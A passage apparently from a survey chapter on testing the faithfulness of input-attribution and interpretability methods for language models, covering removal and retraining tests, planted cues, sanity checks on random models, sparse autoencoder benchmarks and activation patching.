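With a cut-off of one word, the first ranking is better on comprehensiveness and the second on sufficiency. With a cut-off of two words, the results are reversed. The second ranking does better on the deletion curve and the first on the insertion curve. The results differ because "never" and "dull" are positive only as a pair, so removing one of them lowers the positive score more than removing both.

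DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings as a baseline. On film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the outputs, compared with 0.058 for random rankings. LIME may have an advantage in these tests because it also works by removing words. On a fact-checking task, attention scored 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random rankings. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on the film reviews, but it agreed best with the passages that human annotators had marked.

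### Unfamiliar inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a network's accuracy. Their image classifier correctly labeled 76.68% of photographs in a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network had never learned to use it in that form.

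The drop occurred because the original network depended on having a complete image. But removing random pixels was enough to cause it, so a similar drop after removing the top-ranked pixels would not show that the ranking was right. In a simulation with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, Hooker and colleagues removed the uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good.

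For text, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that someone could exploit the problem deliberately. They added a second network to a film-review classifier to detect whether an input was a whole review, only the highlighted words, or a review without them. Whole reviews still went to the original classifier, so the predictions and explanations stayed the same. The combined system returned full confidence in the predicted label when given only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when given the review without them. This raised the comprehensiveness score of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 and that of random highlighting from 0.01 to 0.65. Without the added network, the best real method scored only 0.38.

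This result shows that removal scores can change completely while the model's behaviour on real text stays the same. It is not evidence that published scores are inflated, because ordinary classifiers have no such detector.

### Replacement, retraining and masks

One response is to replace a token with a plausible alternative. Rauba and colleagues swap it for its nearest neighbours, which keeps the text close to the original but tests only small changes. They support their method mainly with illustrative examples.

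Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead average over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_v P(v \mid \text{rest of prompt})\, P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with } v \text{ at position } i)}$$

Averaging over all possible replacements, weighted by their plausibility, avoids an arbitrary choice of replacement, but it takes a lot of computation because the model has to process every possible token at every position. It also gives predictable words a score near zero. In "the Eiffel Tower", for example, the most plausible replacement for "Tower" is "Tower", so the average output barely differs from the original even if the model uses the word.

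ReAGent, a method that needs less computation, takes its replacement tokens from a smaller language model, but it is still slow. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) measured 17.5 seconds per film review on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.63 seconds for gradient times input.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. In their experiments, gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine scores from several noisy copies of an image did much better.

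If the retrained model's accuracy falls further than with random removal, the removed parts probably contained information the original model could use. If it does not, the ranking may be wrong or the information may be available elsewhere in the input. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the second possibility with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A method could correctly identify "great" as the word the model used, but a model retrained without it could learn to rely on "liked" instead.

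Their recursive version of ROAR masks the top-scoring tenth of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores and repeats. A good method should then find "liked" once "great" is masked. On the diabetes task from the attention debate, gradients beat random rankings only in this version. Across eight datasets and two types of model, none of the four methods was consistently best. Integrated Gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and its results rarely justified the extra computation.

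Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar, but it tests a different model from the one that produced the scores. The results are therefore better evidence of which tokens carry information in the data than of which tokens the original model used. Retraining can also distort the results. The new model may infer the correct label from the positions of the masks, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR.

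*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) describes a way to avoid repeated retraining by preparing the model for masks. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 16 classification datasets. They left half of each training batch intact and masked the rest at random rates between 0% and 100%, whereas the original training of such models masks only about 15% of tokens. They could then mask tokens and test the same model that they wanted to explain. To check whether the masked inputs were unfamiliar to the model, they compared its internal states on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. They point out that finding no difference would not prove that there is none.

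In these models, methods that work by masking tokens were generally more faithful than gradient methods. However, the developer has to train the model this way from the start, so researchers cannot apply the test to an existing chatbot. Hsia and colleagues also object that even if a model has seen many masked texts, someone still has to argue that its behaviour on fragments explains its behaviour on whole documents. That argument is easier to make for a claim about deletion, such as "the answer changes without this word", than for a claim about how the model read the complete text.

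### Input reduction and minimal sets

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The remaining words should have been the ones that mattered. This process reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still picked the correct answer from the accompanying passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

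Questions about passages shrank to 2.27 words on average, and questions about images to 2.30. People scored 80.58 on the full passage questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones. They chose a reduced question over one with words removed at random only 54% of the time.

In another case, the passage named the practice grounds of two American football teams, and the question was where the Broncos had practised. "Broncos" was removed first because it had the lowest gradient score. A person could not have answered the question without it, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues attributed this to the model rather than the score, since the model gave the word little weight. Heatmaps also changed sharply during reduction. In a question about which company had won free advertising, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next.

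They traced the problem to overconfidence. Training had rewarded the models for confident answers to sensible questions but never for low confidence on nonsense. Further training to lower their confidence on reduced inputs raised the average length of reduced questions about passages from 2.27 to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

These lengths come from models that predate today's transformers, but Hsia and colleagues later found similar confidence in BERT. Given only the top tenth of the words in a film review, BERT had an average confidence of 85.8% in its original prediction. Given only the other nine tenths, its average confidence was still 77.7%.

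A minimal set of words that preserves a prediction is therefore not necessarily the set that the model used. There may also be several such sets. In the toy review, "funny" alone and "never dull" alone both give a probability of 0.8, so neither can be singled out as the important part. A reduced input also doesn't meet the stricter logical definition of Huang and Marques-Silva, which requires a set of words to guarantee the prediction whatever the other words are. The model gave the right answer when "did" was the only word left, but it is very unlikely to give that answer to every question containing "did".

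### A measure that rewarded keeping more words

Two newer measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, were meant to reduce the problem of unnatural inputs by using the scores as probabilities. For Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the input, and otherwise its embedding becomes zero. Soft-NS then measures how much closer the model's output is to the original output than it would be with a completely blank input. Soft-NC reverses the probabilities, so high-scoring tokens usually disappear, and measures how far the output moves from the original.

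In January 2026, Huang and Chan showed that these measures favour methods with high average scores. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the words in the same order, but Soft-NS keeps an average of 2.4 words for the first method and 0.6 for the second. The first method will usually get a better result because more of the text is left.

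They measured the effect for Llama on film reviews:

| Method | Average words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's internal vectors to zero. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM.

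Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. This preserves the ranking and makes every method keep the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

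With the corrected Soft-NS, random scores fell to last place on the film reviews, and Value Zeroing rose from last place to near the top. Across five datasets and two models, Llama and Mistral, no method was clearly best. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained.

Grad-ELLM had the best average on the corrected Soft-NC for both models, but for one model its lead was only 0.003. For the other, its lead depended on a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores went as high as 2.4 while they stayed below 1 on the other four datasets. Without that dataset, Value Zeroing, attention and one other method would have had higher averages than Grad-ELLM.

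### Disagreement and small samples

Huang and Chan also ran deletion and insertion tests on the classification tasks. On Llama, Value Zeroing did best in the deletion test. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline input, did best in the insertion test. On Mistral, attention did best in the deletion test and plain gradients did best in the insertion test. Grad-ELLM came seventh of nine in the insertion test on both models. Huang and Chan suggest that its scores are spread over many words, so small errors can easily change the words' ranking. Anyone who claims that one method is "more faithful" than another therefore needs to name the test, the model and the task.

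As Madsen, Meade and colleagues note, comparing one method with another also gives no evidence of faithfulness unless the other method is already known to be faithful. Planted answers provide a known reference, but only for the planted case.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, explain a model's summaries and answers by dropping sentences, phrases or words from the source text and measuring how much the new output differs from the original. Users considered some versions of the method more faithful than others that had done about equally well in automated tests. Users' judgements are better evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful.

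Some comparisons are too small to separate the methods. Shilpika and colleagues computed their scores for eight models but compared them with five other methods on only six models and seven prompts. They report that their scores were better than or close to the others in most cases. The models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the researchers adapted the prompts from standard benchmarks. If two methods were equally good, a given one would still win on at least six of seven prompts about 6% of the time. The 42 combinations of model and prompt are not independent tests, because a prompt that suits one method may suit it on every model.

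### Replaying a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers try to find the token that made the answer right or wrong. They cut the text just before a token, then let the model continue $K$ times from the original token and $K$ times from an alternative. The token's credit is the difference in the share of correct answers:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(c_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(c'_k)$$

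where $c_k$ and $c'_k$ are the continuations from the original and alternative tokens, and $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Researchers usually restart the model by feeding the earlier text back in as a new prompt, assuming this restores its original state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested this assumption. Graphics processors round sums slightly differently depending on how they divide up a text and which other requests they are handling. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, this rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

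Matteson ran three small open models on school mathematics problems and chose tokens where the model's top two candidates had been close. He first continued from the stored state the model was in when it wrote the token, then repeated exactly the same requests. Finally, he cleared the stored state and fed the text back in. All three passes used the same random seeds.

In the main experiment, with four continuations on each side, feeding the text back in changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative for 33.8% of tokens, compared with 15.1% for the exact repeat. These percentages exclude tokens whose credit was zero in every pass. Across six set-ups, the exact repeat differed from the first pass on 9% to 23% of tokens, and feeding the text back in added 14 to 28 percentage points.

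Most of the changes were to or from zero, which requires only one of four answers to differ. Reversals between positive and negative were much rarer, at 0.5% to 6.2% after feeding the text back in. The errors also roughly cancelled out, so averages over many tokens are mostly safe, but lists of individual tokens are less so. To compare these lists, Matteson selected the tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction and divided the number selected in both passes by the number selected in either. For the main experiment, the overlap with the first pass was 0.84 for the exact repeat and 0.68 after feeding the text back in. For Phi-4-mini, it was 0.63 and 0.34.

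The study covers only one kind of task, one inference program, and tokens where the choice was close. Matteson did not feed the text back in twice, so he could not measure how consistent that procedure is from one run to the next. He also develops software for saving model states, which gives him an interest in the result, but the remedy he prefers is someone else's software, which always adds numbers in the same order. With that software, all three passes agreed exactly on 395 tokens.

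Reusing the same seeds produces the same few continuations, so the credits are reproducible but not necessarily accurate. If a token makes no difference and the model is right half the time whichever token it continues from, four independent continuations on each side would still give the token a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction 29% of the time. With 16 on each side, this would happen 0.7% of the time.

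## Tests with known answers and with untrained models

Removal tests compare rankings of tokens when nobody knows which ranking is right. To address this, researchers can build a case in which certain tokens must matter and check whether an attribution method finds them. They can also run the method on an untrained model. If the results look as meaningful as they did on the trained model, the method's results are poor evidence about what the trained model learned.

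### Planted shortcuts and suppressor variables

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers. They marked some texts with artificial tokens that indicated the label, then checked whether attribution methods ranked those tokens highest. Some of the most popular settings of these methods did poorly even with the simplest shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues recommended repeating the test for each new combination of model and task.

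A planted token avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human labels because nobody has to guess which words a person would use. But the researcher knows only how they built the data, and a trained model can depend on words unrelated to the label.

Suppose that film reviews on a website contain the word "brilliant" for two reasons. Some reviewers liked the film, and some reviews open with an advertisement that uses the word. Let $b$ be the number of times "brilliant" appears, and let $a$ be 1 if the label "advertisement" appears and 0 if it does not. Good and bad reviews carry advertisements equally often, so $a$ alone is no help in predicting the reviewer's opinion. A good classifier would still use it:

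$$\text{score} = b - a$$

Subtracting $a$ cancels the uses of "brilliant" that come from advertisements. Statisticians call this kind of variable a suppressor. In a bad review with an advertisement, $b$ and $a$ are both 1 and the score is 0. Because the formula is a sum, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all give +1 to "brilliant" and −1 to "advertisement".

Whether the −1 is a mistake depends on whether the question is about the model or the data. Deleting "advertisement" would raise the score, so the word matters to the classifier. But it has no statistical relation to the reviewer's opinion, so a test that accepts only words related to the label would count the −1 as an error. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned in 2014, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, that a large weight on a signal does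 not show that the signal is related to what the model predicts. Anyone who plants an answer therefore has to decide whether it describes the data or the model, and testing a claim about what the model relies on requires an answer that describes the model.

### A password in a long text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues planted a fact in the prompt instead of a shortcut in the training data. Each prompt had general instructions, a long irrelevant text with a made-up fact inserted in it, and a question about that fact. In one prompt, an essay about a weekend on an island off Maine gave the password to "the zone of Hagazin" as "Yin". The model could not have known the password from training. After checking that it answered correctly, the researchers scored every input token for its effect on the output "Yin".

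Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score that falls on the instructions, the planted fact and the question. These are the results for Mistral 7B, an open model:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% |
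| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% |

TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values, AtMan suppresses the attention to a token and measures the effect, and AT2 fits a linear model. TDD uses the model's distribution over next tokens. ABO is Zhang and colleagues' own method. They also plotted results for a seventh existing method, attention rollout.

In the longer prompts, every existing method put more than 94% of its score on text unrelated to the question. In a heatmap from AT2, much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error grows with prompt length.

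Much of this growth comes from the larger number of irrelevant tokens in the longer prompt. The equal-score row implies about 72 relevant tokens at either length, so the rest of the score is divided among over ten times as many irrelevant tokens in the longer prompt. With AT2, the average relevant token scored 3.3 times as much as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and 8.2 times as much at 10,000. By that comparison, AT2 got better at separating them. All six existing methods in the table also improved relative to equal scores as prompts got longer, on both Mistral and a DeepSeek model. On Llama 2, an older model, four of the six got worse relative to equal scores between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, and gradient times input fell slightly below equal scores.

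The hit ratio depends on how a method spreads its scores as well as on how it ranks the tokens. Suppose each of the 72 relevant tokens scores 3 and each of the 928 others scores 1. The hit ratio is 216/1,144, or 19%. Squaring every score keeps the ranking the same but raises the hit ratio to 648/1,576, or 41%. This rise of 22 percentage points is nearly as large as the gap between AT2 and ABO. ABO adds an adjustable number to each token's raw attention scores and tunes these numbers to make the output more probable, with a penalty that favours small values for most tokens. The penalty concentrates the scores on a few tokens, which could explain some of ABO's lead.

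A method could also get a perfect hit ratio without finding the password, by putting its whole score on the general instructions, which count as relevant. A stricter hit ratio would count only the planted sentence as relevant.

### One example that settles a rule

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, tested whether attribution methods could find the one example in a prompt that settles which rule applies. In one task, most examples look like "aa → aaaa", which fits both "add two letters" and "double the number of letters". One example, "ttt → ttttt", fits only the first rule. The prompt ends with "x →". If the model answers "xxx" rather than "xx", it has applied the right rule, and the attribution method should give the "ttt" example the highest score.

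They built five tasks of this kind and a simpler one in which the model had to look up a value from earlier in the prompt. Each task had 360 questions. They fine-tuned six open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the tasks, left out the questions the models got wrong, and added up the scores of the tokens in each example.

Occlusion, which Ye and colleagues carried out by blocking all attention to an example, generally did best. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm was usually ahead and Integrated Gradients came last on all six tasks. Attention weights mostly failed. Ye and colleagues also asked the models which example had been most informative. The models' answers got worse as prompts grew longer but improved with model size, while gradient methods tended to get worse in larger models. No method worked reliably across tasks and models.

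On the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, gradient methods kept or improved their accuracy as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, even though a random guess became ten times less likely to be right. This is consistent with the falling hit ratios in the password test, because Ye and colleagues checked whether the right example ranked first or second, and an example can rank that high with a small share of the total score.

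### Checking that the model uses the planted answer

Occlusion should have been nearly perfect in Ye and colleagues' test, because nobody can work out the rule without the decisive example. In fact it often missed it. To find out why, they removed the example and measured how often Gemma-2-2B still gave the right answer:

| Choice of rule (A or B) | Right without the example, if A is correct | Right without the example, if B is correct | Occlusion ranks the example first |
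|---|---|---|---|
| Letter's position or odd letter out | 98% | 0.5% | 56% |
| Add or multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92% |
| Verb or object | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tense or article | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51% |

In three of the tasks, the model had a default rule that it almost always applied when the examples left the choice open. Each rule was correct for half of the questions. In the verb-or-object task, for example, the decisive example was unnecessary half of the time, because it only confirmed what the model would have answered anyway. Occlusion ranked the decisive example first in 50% of cases. This may have been the right result, in which case the mistake was to assume that the example always mattered.

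The default rule is only part of the explanation. In the last task, occlusion found the example in just 51% of cases, even though the model had only a moderate preference.

Researchers who build a cue into the data therefore also have to remove or change it and confirm that the answer changes. The made-up password largely passes this check, because the model has no other source for it. But Zhang and colleagues also assume that the essay around the password has no effect on the output. A correct answer does not establish that, since irrelevant text could lower the probability the model gives the password without changing its answer. When they planted three conflicting passwords, the models consistently favored the first, so a fact's position can matter as well as its content.

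### From planted cues to ordinary text

Occlusion suits tests with planted cues because the cue is usually the only evidence for the answer, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours it. Ordinary text tends to contain several pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, and occlusion can miss them all because removing one leaves the others in place. A method's success with a single planted cue is therefore not good evidence that it would find the reasons for a film review's rating.

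Zhang and colleagues also tried their methods on ordinary text. They took questions about Wikipedia articles, deleted the 90% of tokens with the lowest scores and had Qwen3-14B answer from what was left. Accuracy was 65% with ABO's ranking, 56% with AT2's and 41% with the gradient norm's, compared with 4% for the equal-score baseline. AtMan came just behind AT2, so the order of the best three was the same as in most of the password tests. The gradient norm had barely beaten equal scores on the password prompts, but here its ranking preserved far more of the useful text than the baseline did, so a ranking with a low hit ratio can still be useful. The usual doubt about unnatural inputs in removal tests applies to all the rankings here.

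If a method misses a cue that the model verifiably uses, its explanation of that model is unfaithful. If it finds the cue, this shows only that it can find cues of that kind in that model. How well the result applies to other cues depends on how similar they are, so Bastings and colleagues sensibly advise repeating the test for each model and task.

### Randomising a trained model

Tests on untrained models became popular through *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues studied heatmaps for image classifiers. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the heatmaps. In another, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels. In the first test, plain gradients gave clearly different maps. Guided backpropagation, a method that passes only positive signals back through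 the network, gave nearly the same maps even after they had randomised the upper layers. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using a classifier.

If a map stays the same when random weights replace the learned ones, it cannot be explaining what the learned weights do, so failing this test is informative. Passing is less informative because the map only has to change, and even a method that generated random maps using the network's weights as the seed would pass every time.

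Binder, Weber and colleagues made a similar criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), showing that uninformative noise maps easily score well on these checks. They also found a reason to be careful with failures. Randomising a network from the top leaves the lower layers intact, and the parts with large activations are likely to keep a strong influence on the output even through random weights above them, so a faithful map would keep some of its original shape. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), objected to the choice of tasks. Using simple tasks they designed, they found that some of the original conclusions may have come from the tasks and not from the methods.

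These criticisms don't invalidate the basic comparison, but they make its result less conclusive. How similar a map should stay depends on how much of the original computation remains after randomisation, and nobody has a general formula for that.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of many:

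$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Each feature has its own direction $d_j$ and an activity $z_j$, which is 0 for most features at any one time. The SAE's encoder computes the activities, and its decoder contains the directions. Researchers give a feature a name, such as "legal terms", based on the texts that activate it, and may then describe the model as representing that concept.

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so language models usually name them. One model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description. The same model or another one then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

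In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared these scores for trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One random version was the model before any training. Two others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and one of these kept the trained token embeddings. As a further control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for each token, even when the same token repeated.

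For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding that the scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

The scores may well be accurate for the random models. In a random transformer, every occurrence of "river" starts from the same embedding, so an SAE can find a feature active on "river", and a language model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues point out that random weights preserve this kind of structure. If a state is a weighted sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a weighted sum of new directions with the same coefficients. Their experiments with small networks suggest that random layers may even make the structure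 sparser.

To tell simple features from abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy $H$ of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it stayed low, as it would if most features responded to one or a few particular tokens. The control had high entropy throughout even though its features meant nothing, so high entropy alone is not evidence of abstraction.

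A high interpretability score is therefore evidence that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the model learned the concept in training. Heap and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs find more in trained models than in untrained ones, and their entropy results suggest that SAEs do.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (February 2026) reversed the comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the trained language model and randomising parts of the SAE. They first trained SAEs on artificial states in 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 features. When some directions were far more common than others, as is typical of real models, the SAEs captured 71% of the variance in the states. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true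 directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reproduce a model's states fairly well even if most of its features are wrong.

They then trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B with one part held at, or close to, its random starting values. Probing measures how well the single most relevant feature predicts a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language. Editing measures whether changing features alters one fact without altering others, for instance by making the model place Paris in Japan while its people still speak French. For one popular SAE design, the results were:

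| SAE | Variance captured | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to their summary, the random baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the figures for probing and editing come from different baselines. The baseline that matched on editing scored 0.66 on probing, and the one that came close on probing scored 0.55 on editing. Across two language models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the tests could easily have missed real differences in the others.

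The directions in the "close to random" baseline can also be partly learned. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which allows a direction of the form $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, including a learned one. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 with something learned is substantial. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such a direction almost never reaches a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature, but it can still point partly towards one. When they raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a learned part of only about 0.31, the editing score fell slightly to 0.68 and the probing score fell to 0.64.

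The encoder of this baseline was also trained freely. Interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so the score of 0.87 belongs to features whose activity was learned. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Their results show that a good score is possible without fully learned directions and that reporting the score alone is not enough, but they do not show that a random SAE is as good as a trained one.

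TopK's advantage on the artificial states, where the correct answers were known, also disappeared on real states. There, its partly random versions again performed almost as well as the fully trained SAE.

### The case for trained models, and noisy benchmarks

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used a wider set of measures to compare SAEs on a trained and an untrained Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The SAEs on the trained model did clearly better on probing and on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting a few features can stop a classifier from using an unwanted clue, such as gender when predicting a profession. They did only slightly better on interpretability, and worse on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting the features for one class leaves classifiers for other classes unharmed.

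Karvonen and colleagues also report that classifiers reading the models' full internal states reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one. These figures describe the language models, not the SAEs. High accuracy from such a classifier doesn't by itself show that the model learned the information in training. An untrained transformer's internal states still preserve information about which words a text contains, and those words are often enough to identify a topic or a profession. The 92% accuracy in Joshi and colleagues' sentiment example would be much less impressive if the same layer of an untrained model gave 84%.

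How much weight the SAE comparison can bear depends on the measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited them in May 2026. He had also worked on SAEBench. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores have to be before the difference is reliable:

| Measure | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
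| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.004 |
| Editing | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.031 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.083 |

These thresholds account only for the noise from repeating a measurement, and retraining the SAE adds more noise. Chanin found that most measures could not reliably distinguish SAEs that differed in a single setting.

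A measure can also be consistent but wrong, so Chanin tested three measures on artificial data with known features. Probing generally gave higher scores to SAEs that had recovered more of the true directions. With 10 features, targeted probe perturbation scores were almost unrelated to how well an SAE had recovered those directions (a rank correlation of −0.03). Spurious correlation removal did reasonably well with 10 features, at 0.65, but with 500 the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even with 10 features, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of 35 trained ones. On a real language model, scores for both perturbation and removal could fall as an SAE's training went on, and Chanin recommends using neither measure. He could not test measures of interpretability or editing this way because they need real language.

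This removes one of the trained model's clearest advantages in SAEBench, and also its only disadvantage. Its advantage on probing remains, and that measure tracks the truth reasonably well. After the audit, Korznikov and colleagues' near-ties also look like weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. Their probing gap of 0.03 is smaller than 0.035, the smallest gap that the five-dataset version can reliably detect from single scores. For editing, their scores varied by about 0.04 to 0.05 between training runs, far more than the gap of 0.01. Reporting the margin of error would make this noise visible, which is part of the case for treating explanations as statistical estimates.

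An SAE that clearly beats its random baselines on a reliable measure has captured something that the random parts could not supply. This supports a claim about the SAE as a whole, but the label on any single feature could still be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "reasoning" could predict very well whether a text contains reasoning while responding only to certain words.

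## Interventions inside the model

Removing a word and rerunning a model can show that the output depends on the word, but not how the word's information reaches the output. To find that out, researchers change the model's internal state while it processes a text and measure how the output changes.

### Knockout, ablation and patching

Attention knockout blocks attention from one position to another. If a researcher sets one of a head's raw scores to minus infinity, the softmax function turns it into a weight of exactly 0, and the other weights grow so that the total is still 1. In the earlier "not good" example, the opening marker had a weight of 0.8 and each word had 0.1. Blocking "not" changes the weights to about 0.89 for the marker, 0 for "not" and 0.11 for "good". The text stays the same, so other heads can still attend to "not".

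Ablation removes the contribution of a whole component, such as a head or a layer. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a model.

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the state from another run of the same model. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and stores its states. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one state with the stored one, and check how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer shows where the model handles the landmark. It doesn't show where the model handles the language of the prompt,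 because both prompts are in English. To find that, the researcher could take the states from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

### Sufficient and necessary components

Patching can go in two directions between a clean run, which shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted run, which doesn't. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers during training, offers both and likewise matches them to sufficiency and necessity.

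The two tests can disagree. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which determines the answer:

| Design | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
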